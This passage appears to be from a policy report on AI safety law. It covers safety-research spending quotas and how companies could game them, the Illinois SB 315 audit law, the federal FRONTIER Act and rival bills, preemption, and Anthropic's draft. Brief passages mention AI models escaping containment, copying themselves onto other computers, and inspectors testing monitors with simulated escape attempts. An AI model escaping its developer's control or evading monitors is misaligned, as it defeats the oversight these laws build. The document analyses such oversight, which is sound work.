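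In Gan's model, safety research can take computing power from customer service or from capability research, and which one hurts customers less depends on what happens when the period of rapid progress ends. If the computing power that capability research no longer needs can go straight to customers, they lose a lot when that period ends late, and they lose less by giving up some service earlier. Otherwise, delay hurts them little, and it is better for them if the computing power comes from capability research. Becker's bill, as KALW describes it, lets the company choose the source.

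In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research funded by customers and concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and in a milder one from 25% to 14%. Gan says these figures follow from assumed risk judgments and aren't estimates of the real probability. The more general reason to spend early is that knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk, and computing power is worth less to customers while there is less of it and the models are weaker. A flat yearly percentage doesn't account for the advantage of spending early.

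One of the model's results is somewhat encouraging for legislators. A regulator who has to fix a constant share for safety research before knowing how productive that research will be loses little by committing early. This doesn't hold when safety work also advances capability, which may often be the case in practice.

### How a quota weakens

A legislature could soften a duty to spend on safety research in two short edits. The three clauses here are hypothetical, as is the company, which spends 2% of its research budget on safety.

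| Clause | Is the company breaking it? |
|---|---|
| "A large frontier developer shall spend at least 10% of its research budget on safety research, as the Safety Office defines it." | Yes |
| "A large frontier developer shall devote adequate resources to safety research." | Only if a regulator or court decides that 2% is inadequate |
| "A large frontier developer shall publish its yearly spending on safety research." | No, once it has published the 2% |

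The middle clause has some merit. A developer whose models pose little danger may need less research than one whose models can hack into banks, and a 10% requirement would be wrong for both. But somebody has to decide what "adequate" means, and the company will usually have better information and more lawyers than whoever decides.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already uses this sort of wording. Companies undertake that their management will oversee an allocation of resources "appropriate" to the risks. The measure names staff, money, information and computing power, so a company can't comply by appointing a safety director with no budget, but it sets no amount for any of them. The resources are for the people who manage the risks of the company's own models, so a company could satisfy the measure without doing any research. The Code didn't dilute the AI Act here, because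 Article 55 of the Act never set a share of spending for safety research.

The duty to publish spending on safety research would still be useful if every company had to count it the same way. If each can choose its own definition, a company that reports 12% may be doing less safety research than a competitor that reports 4%.

### Meeting a 10% quota without new research

A quota can also fail with its wording intact. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $2 billion and spends $60 million of it, or 3%, on what it has always called safety research. A new law requires 10%, or $200 million. The company's finance department goes through the existing projects and finds the missing $140 million:

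| Existing work | Amount | Why it might count as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, as the company always defined it | $60 million | It is safety research |
| Reducing false answers in the company's office software | $70 million | Honesty and robustness |
| Filters that large customers demand | $40 million | Protection against misuse |
| Testing new models for reliability | $30 million | Evaluation |
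| Total | $200 million | |

The company has met the quota without running an additional experiment. None of the labels is absurd, since each resembles an item on the list by Bengio and colleagues.

It could also keep spending $60 million and reclassify $1.4 billion of its research as "product development". That would reduce its research budget to $600 million, and $60 million would be 10% of it.

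Independent verification would catch a company that misreports its spending more easily than one that labels capability research as safety research. Gan cites work suggesting that regulators can detect and measure computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and honest safety research can also advance capability. An auditor could confirm that the company spent $70 million on reducing false answers but be unable to say whether the law should count that as safety research.

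A statute could exclude work that the company would have done anyway for commercial reasons, but an auditor can't observe what would have happened without the law. The statute could instead require an increase over an earlier year's spending. That would stop the relabelling if the same definition applied to both years. But it would be hardest on companies that already spent a lot, and a company that expected the law could cut its spending first.

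Publishing a list of projects would probably help more. Outside researchers could then see if, for example, a third of a company's "safety research" was about office software. Gan describes a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for "transparent" safety research. Transparency would also let competitors use the results, although some findings, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish.

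### Health insurers and Indian companies

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or 85% in the market for large employers. Lawyers call this share the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers, so it gains nothing by missing the target.

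Most of an insurer's qualifying spending is payments to doctors and hospitals, which are invoiced, but the vaguer category of "quality improvement" still caused trouble. Federal examiners found insurers counting overheads such as marketing, and in 2022 the government clarified that only spending directly related to better care would qualify. Almost all the spending counted toward an AI safety research quota would be of this vaguer kind.

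Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that insurers below the rule's threshold mostly reached it through higher medical costs. Claims rose by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums didn't fall. Some of the extra money may have bought better care, but the quota gave insurers no reason to check. An AI company could similarly comply by running expensive experiments from which it learned little.

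India's rule became stricter. Under the Companies Act 2013, companies above certain sizes were supposed to spend 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why in its annual report. Since January 2021, such a company has had to transfer the unspent money to a fund on a government list or, for a continuing project, to a special account that it must use within three years. A company that fails to do so owes a penalty of twice the amount it should have transferred, up to 10 million rupees.

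A weak spending duty can become a strong one, but the quota may have discouraged generous companies even in its weak form. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies spending less than 2% increased their spending after the law took effect, while large companies that had spent more than 2% cut theirs. If California set a 10% quota, investors might ask a developer that already spent 15% why it was spending five percentage points more than required.

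India's rule on leftover money would be worth copying. Under a similar rule, a developer that couldn't show it had spent its quota on qualifying research would pay the shortfall to an independent research fund. Auditors could then be strict without forcing a company to invent projects at the end of the year, though some companies would still relabel other work as safety research.

### Measuring outcomes instead

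Becker compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, and asked who would board it. A passenger would want to know whether the aeroplane is safe, and the share of its manufacturer's budget spent on safety research is at best a clue to that.

The basic argument for regulating outcomes is that a spending quota can punish the wrong company. If one developer controls its models well with 4% of its research budget and another fails with 12%, a 10% quota penalizes only the first. A quota also gives developers no credit for finding a cheaper method.

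Bengio and colleagues wanted rules on outcomes as well as spending. They would require developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system will stay within set limits, supported by evidence and falsifiable claims. Governments would set those limits, have experts assess the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims were wrong. *Affirmative safety* (2024) borrows a similar approach from risk management in other fields, where a company must show that its activity is acceptably safe before going ahead. Under either scheme, a company would decide how much research it needed, and one with poor evidence would need more.

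Testing isn't yet good enough to support a general limit on how dangerous a model may be, so requiring narrower outcomes is more practical. For example, an inspector could plant 100 simulated escape attempts in a company's training runs, count how many its monitors caught, and measure how quickly the company stopped them. A company that caught 95 would pass and one that caught 40 would fail, regardless of how much either had spent on research. The inspector would have to keep changing the simulated attempts, or companies would build monitors that recognised only those.

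Outcome rules also have a gap that a spending duty could fill. A company that must pass this year's inspection will pay for research that helps it pass, but it has little reason to work on problems that may arise with models in five years, or to share what it learns with competitors. A quota limited to published research of this kind would be less than a third of any company's budget, and it would be harder to meet by counting unrelated spending, such as office software.

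## Independent audits and federal bills: whether the rules are getting stronger again

In 2025, defenders of disclosure laws often called them a first step. When the Illinois Senate debated a frontier AI bill in May 2026, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab asked whether such laws would become a "springboard" to stronger rules or lock in a modest baseline, Shaw Local reported.

By early December 2026, the evidence was mixed on whether the rules were getting stronger again. Illinois had followed the California and New York approach and added a mandatory outside audit, and several members of Congress wanted to go further. But Congress had enacted none of their bills, and some would override the state laws already in force.

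### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

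Most of the law follows SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the $500 million revenue line and the framework that each company writes for itself. The audit is the main addition. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly check of whether the company:

- published a framework on the required topics and followed it
- published a report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments
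- sent the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally
- avoided false or misleading statements about these risks and about its own compliance

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

This audit checks compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to test any model. The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents, but doesn't mention access to staff or models. An auditor could ask for the records of a biological weapons test and confirm that the published summary matches them, but probably couldn't insist on running the test again.

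In the hypothetical example from the discussion of SB 53, an Illinois auditor would report Company A's one missing test but would probably find Company B compliant, because its two afternoons of questions satisfied its vague promise. The law calls for recommendations on how a company could better comply with its framework, but not for an opinion on whether the framework is good.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. Verification could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders had only the published documents, but an auditor with the internal records could have checked whether OpenAI had settled on its disputed reading of its own framework before the release.

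### What follows a bad audit

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even if those officials ask for the report, the company may black out trade secrets and security details, so the auditor can see more than the state does. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

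Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed, a bad audit doesn't stop a release or trigger an automatic fine. The Attorney General would have to sue, and could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits apply both to a company that departs from its framework and to one that never has the audit done, so a company that expected a very damaging first report could skip the audit and face the same maximum fine as for one of the breaches it was hiding.

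Senators delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 in amendments that Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency helped to shape. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so the first auditors will have little Illinois history to check. Most of the companies, however, will have followed a Californian framework for two years.

The new Illinois law also copies SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face, which came within a week of the signing, would have been as hard to classify in Illinois as it was in California.

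Still, the law supports the claim that disclosure can be a first step. California cut the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Ten months later, another state that had used SB 53 as its model enacted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have. Disclosure also played a small part in the debate, where the witness from Secure AI relied on companies' own published evaluations. It is hard to say how much the disclosure laws contributed to this, since the leading companies had published such results before any law required it.

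### Who would do the audits

Few companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit, so each client will matter a great deal to an auditor. An audit firm with four clients that pay equal fees, for example, would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a harsh report.

To protect auditors' independence, Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor may still lose money by being strict.

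An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid can matter a lot. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Illinois could copy the central pool fairly easily, because it already collects fees from large developers to run the program. Repeating the measurements would be harder, since no simple reading shows whether a company followed its framework.

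The supply of competent auditors is also uncertain. Illinois calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier safety. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, but many of the best have worked for the companies they would audit. Some exclusions are needed to keep audits independent, but excluding everyone who has worked for these companies may leave too few auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude anyone who recently worked for the audited company or owns shares in it.

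Demand for external auditors will arrive before 2028 anyway, because the six companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire them by the end of 2026. This gives auditors a chance to practise, but it also lets the companies learn which auditors are easy to work with.

California's two measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the bodies that check AI developers. The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Neither 2025 version would have required developers to hire an auditor or certifier.

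The 2025 versions therefore took the opposite approach to Illinois, which created demand for audits first and left the market to supply them. SB 813's legal protection would have given companies a good reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If the certificate turned out to be wrong, people injured by the model would have found it harder to win compensation.

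### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The main federal proposal began on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). They later split it into 11 bills and introduced its safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into two tiers. A large developer is one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It would have to publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor every year, much as in Illinois. But a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the framework, and the auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

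Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the June draft used the same $500 million annual revenue threshold as the state laws. The new test would cover the investor-funded laboratories that are not subject to the most important duties in the state laws.

The second tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The Illinois audit doesn't include that judgement. If Company B were in this tier, a competent verifier would tell the government that two afternoons of questions weren't enough.

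The verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. California and New York have no such standard, but this one would still allow some large, avoidable risks. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected harm is 0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if its developer left out a $1 million filter that could remove most of the risk, whereas a duty of reasonable care would probably require the filter.

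Verifiers would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold a bad one. They would also have to describe any important limits the company had placed on their access. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a financial reason to be strict, which might offset their fear of losing a client. But it works only if somebody discovers the failure, and the most serious failures are rare.

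Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, adds that competing organisations could keep improving their methods. This is a good answer to the worry that a statute would lock in an outdated test. But verifiers could also compete by setting weaker requirements. The Commerce official would have to approve each verifier's plan, so the system's strictness would depend heavily on that official.

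The bill does not specify any test that a developer must run. But its framework clause is written as if the company assesses each model for dangerous capabilities, and a verifier would have to include in its plan the benchmarks and methods it intended to use. In practice, a top-tier developer would probably find it very hard to avoid testing.

The FRONTIER Act would make incident reporting much stricter than it is under the state laws. It drops the condition that somebody be hurt, so any loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights, would have to be reported within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists a maximum civil penalty of $10 million for defying such an order.

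A less obvious weakness of the bill is that the Commerce official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but couldn't lower them. As in California, only a new statute could extend the law to equally dangerous models that cost less to build.

The duty to hire a verifier would also begin only a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client, so it would never start if no organisation qualified. PolicyRisk reports that the Government Accountability Office would monitor the market's capacity, but monitoring wouldn't increase the number of verifiers. The licensing rules could take 180 days to write, so even in a good case the first assessments might be about eighteen months away.

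### Bills that would put the government in charge

Other members of Congress would rather have officials examine the models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

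This is the clearest testing duty among the federal bills, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a bad result. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. In a sense, the bill applies the disclosure-first argument to testing, because the government would collect evidence before deciding on a limit, though it would produce that evidence itself.

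A later bill, which opponents blocked, would have given the government access to models for 45 days before release, compared with the voluntary 30 days in the June 2026 order. The American AI Security Act would also compel access, but a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline.

American drug law used to work in a similar way. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug if officials didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days. The deadline put pressure on a small agency, but officials could restart the clock by asking for more data. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the American market this way. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval. The history suggests that automatic release can be a workable start if officials can stop the clock when a company's evidence is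 poor. Without that power, the strictness of the review would depend on how many staff were available.

| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Large and very large frontier developers | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Frontier developers |
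| What must they do? | Take part in government testing | Publish and follow a framework; hire auditors and, in the top tier, verifiers | Test for serious risks; publish plans and reports; accept outside evaluators | Give the National Security Agency access |
| Before what event? | Release | Release, for reports; audits are yearly | Release, for reports; evaluations are regular | Release |
| By what standard? | The department's tests, with no pass mark | Government minimums; in the top tier, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | A near-term risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, for a halt | The agency's own review |
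| Checked by whom? | The Department of Energy | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The National Security Agency |
| With what consequence? | At least $1 million a day for releasing without taking part | Up to $1 million a day for each violation; emergency orders | A court can halt the model | Release waits, unless the government misses its deadline |
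| Position in early December 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it | A private draft | Not enacted |

### How a ceiling can weaken the rules

A federal ceiling overrides stricter state laws, while a federal floor leaves them in force. For example, if Congress required companies to report serious incidents within 15 days (an invented figure), states could keep a shorter deadline only if the federal rule were a floor.

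| | Before the federal law | With a ceiling | With a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a 3-day deadline | 3 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| State with a 30-day deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| State with no law | No deadline | 15 days | 15 days |

The floor and the ceiling both help people in the second and third states. But the ceiling also weakens the first state's rule and prevents the other two from later choosing three days. The floor can't lower any state's standard, though it may make state legislators feel less need to act.

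The FRONTIER Act's July text is stricter than the state laws in most respects, so overriding them would mainly limit what states could do in the future. BillTrack50 says the bill would override state laws that impose new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The earlier June draft went further and would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal duties to publish and hire auditors would expire after the same three years unless Congress renewed them.

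Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, says a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte also lists a uniform standard among the bill's benefits. Trahan stresses that states could still enforce their laws on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and children's safety. The July text would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and to sue developers for breaking its transparency and audit rules. This would remove one danger of a federal ceiling, that the only agency allowed to enforce a law might lose interest in doing so.

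Critics point out that Congress is now borrowing rules the states wrote. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said in The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* that states were leading on AI regulation because of "political paralysis in Congress". Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called for "legislative humility", since setting a federal ceiling means assuming that no state will think of a better approach. Illinois added compulsory audits within a year of California's law. The June draft would have barred any state from doing so during its freeze.

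Illinois avoids duplicate rules in another way. A developer may comply with the state's law by following a federal one instead, but only if the federal law's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that takes this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks Illinois law.

In November, Trahan moved closer to the critics' position. Her rewrite would override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

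A federal minimum standard will leave courts to settle some disputes over whether a state law is stricter. Illinois has a shorter reporting deadline than California, but a federal law with a 15-day deadline and a much wider definition of an incident might be stricter overall than the Illinois law. A judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Congress could avoid much of this by keeping every state duty in force unless a company couldn't obey both the state and federal laws.

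### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft, which the company shared with a few congressional offices, would make testing compulsory for the largest developers. Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

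When the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics. Mowshowitz quoted him at length on thezvi and disagreed with most of what he said.

They were furthest apart on state law. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and even then narrowly. He thought common rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. The draft would keep state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Anthropic planned to clarify that states could still regulate evaluators and the ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz welcomed the clarification but replied that the draft wasn't the very strong standard Anthropic itself demanded.

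Cimino and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how to stop a model in an emergency. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but also to guard against abuse of such a large power. Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards.

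Mowshowitz is more convincing here. A company whose safe model is wrongly halted for ten days loses ten days of sales, but if a judge takes ten days to halt a model that is copying itself onto other computers, the order may come too late. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, particularly after the government used export controls against Anthropic's own Fable model. An emergency order that takes effect immediately but lapses unless a judge confirms it within a week would address most of both concerns.

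Cimino defended the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds as coming directly from California law, though he agreed that they should probably be revisited. Mowshowitz thought the Hugging Face attack had shown that they were too high, because it would not have triggered anything. This criticism is partly unfair because, according to Cimino, the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, whatever the damage. The test for halting a model is also based on foreseeable risk, so casualties would not have to occur first. But a judge might find it hard to conclude that agents that had not yet hurt anyone were about to cause a billion dollars of damage.

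They agreed that letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model was an improvement. Cimino also admitted that Anthropic was still looking for a way to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluator most likely to be lenient. This gap is serious because the evaluator may be the government's only source of inside information.

Some of the disagreement was about tactics. Cimino said the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that put no limits on regulation. Mowshowitz thought it was a mistake to open with a compromise when the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for regulation and Congress was about to change hands. He considered the draft weaker on balance than the FRONTIER Act. He was right about emergency powers, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without first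 going to court. It is less clear whether Anthropic's draft is weaker on testing, since it requires testing outright.

### Congress before and after the election

The summer's incidents led to proposals more quickly than to votes. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in August for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. On 17 September, Obernolte instead hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and referral to committee, both on 23 July.

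The Senate made even less progress. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of its commerce committee, had been negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said they still had no agreement, so the committee couldn't vote on a bill until after the election.

Democrats won majorities in both houses on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their choice. Many people object to data centers because of electricity bills or noise, so the poll doesn't show that these voters wanted compulsory testing.

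The result makes a federal floor more likely than a ceiling, because Democrats will control the committees and many of them dislike overriding state law. In June, the leaders of the House Democrats' own AI commission said the Obernolte–Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". But Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a Senate filibuster. President Trump has rejected mandatory licensing, and might well veto a bill that required approval before release. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

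Audit requirements probably have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. Bills that would let officials delay a release don't have comparable support from both groups, although Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models.

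In early December, the Democrats had not settled on a bill or on who would write one. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one begins in January 2027, and Trahan, Hawley and the others will have to introduce theirs again.

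The states may act first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, so more states could follow Illinois. If they do, a federal ceiling would have more state laws to block. If Congress passes a ceiling before January 2028, the Illinois audit requirement could disappear before it is ever used.
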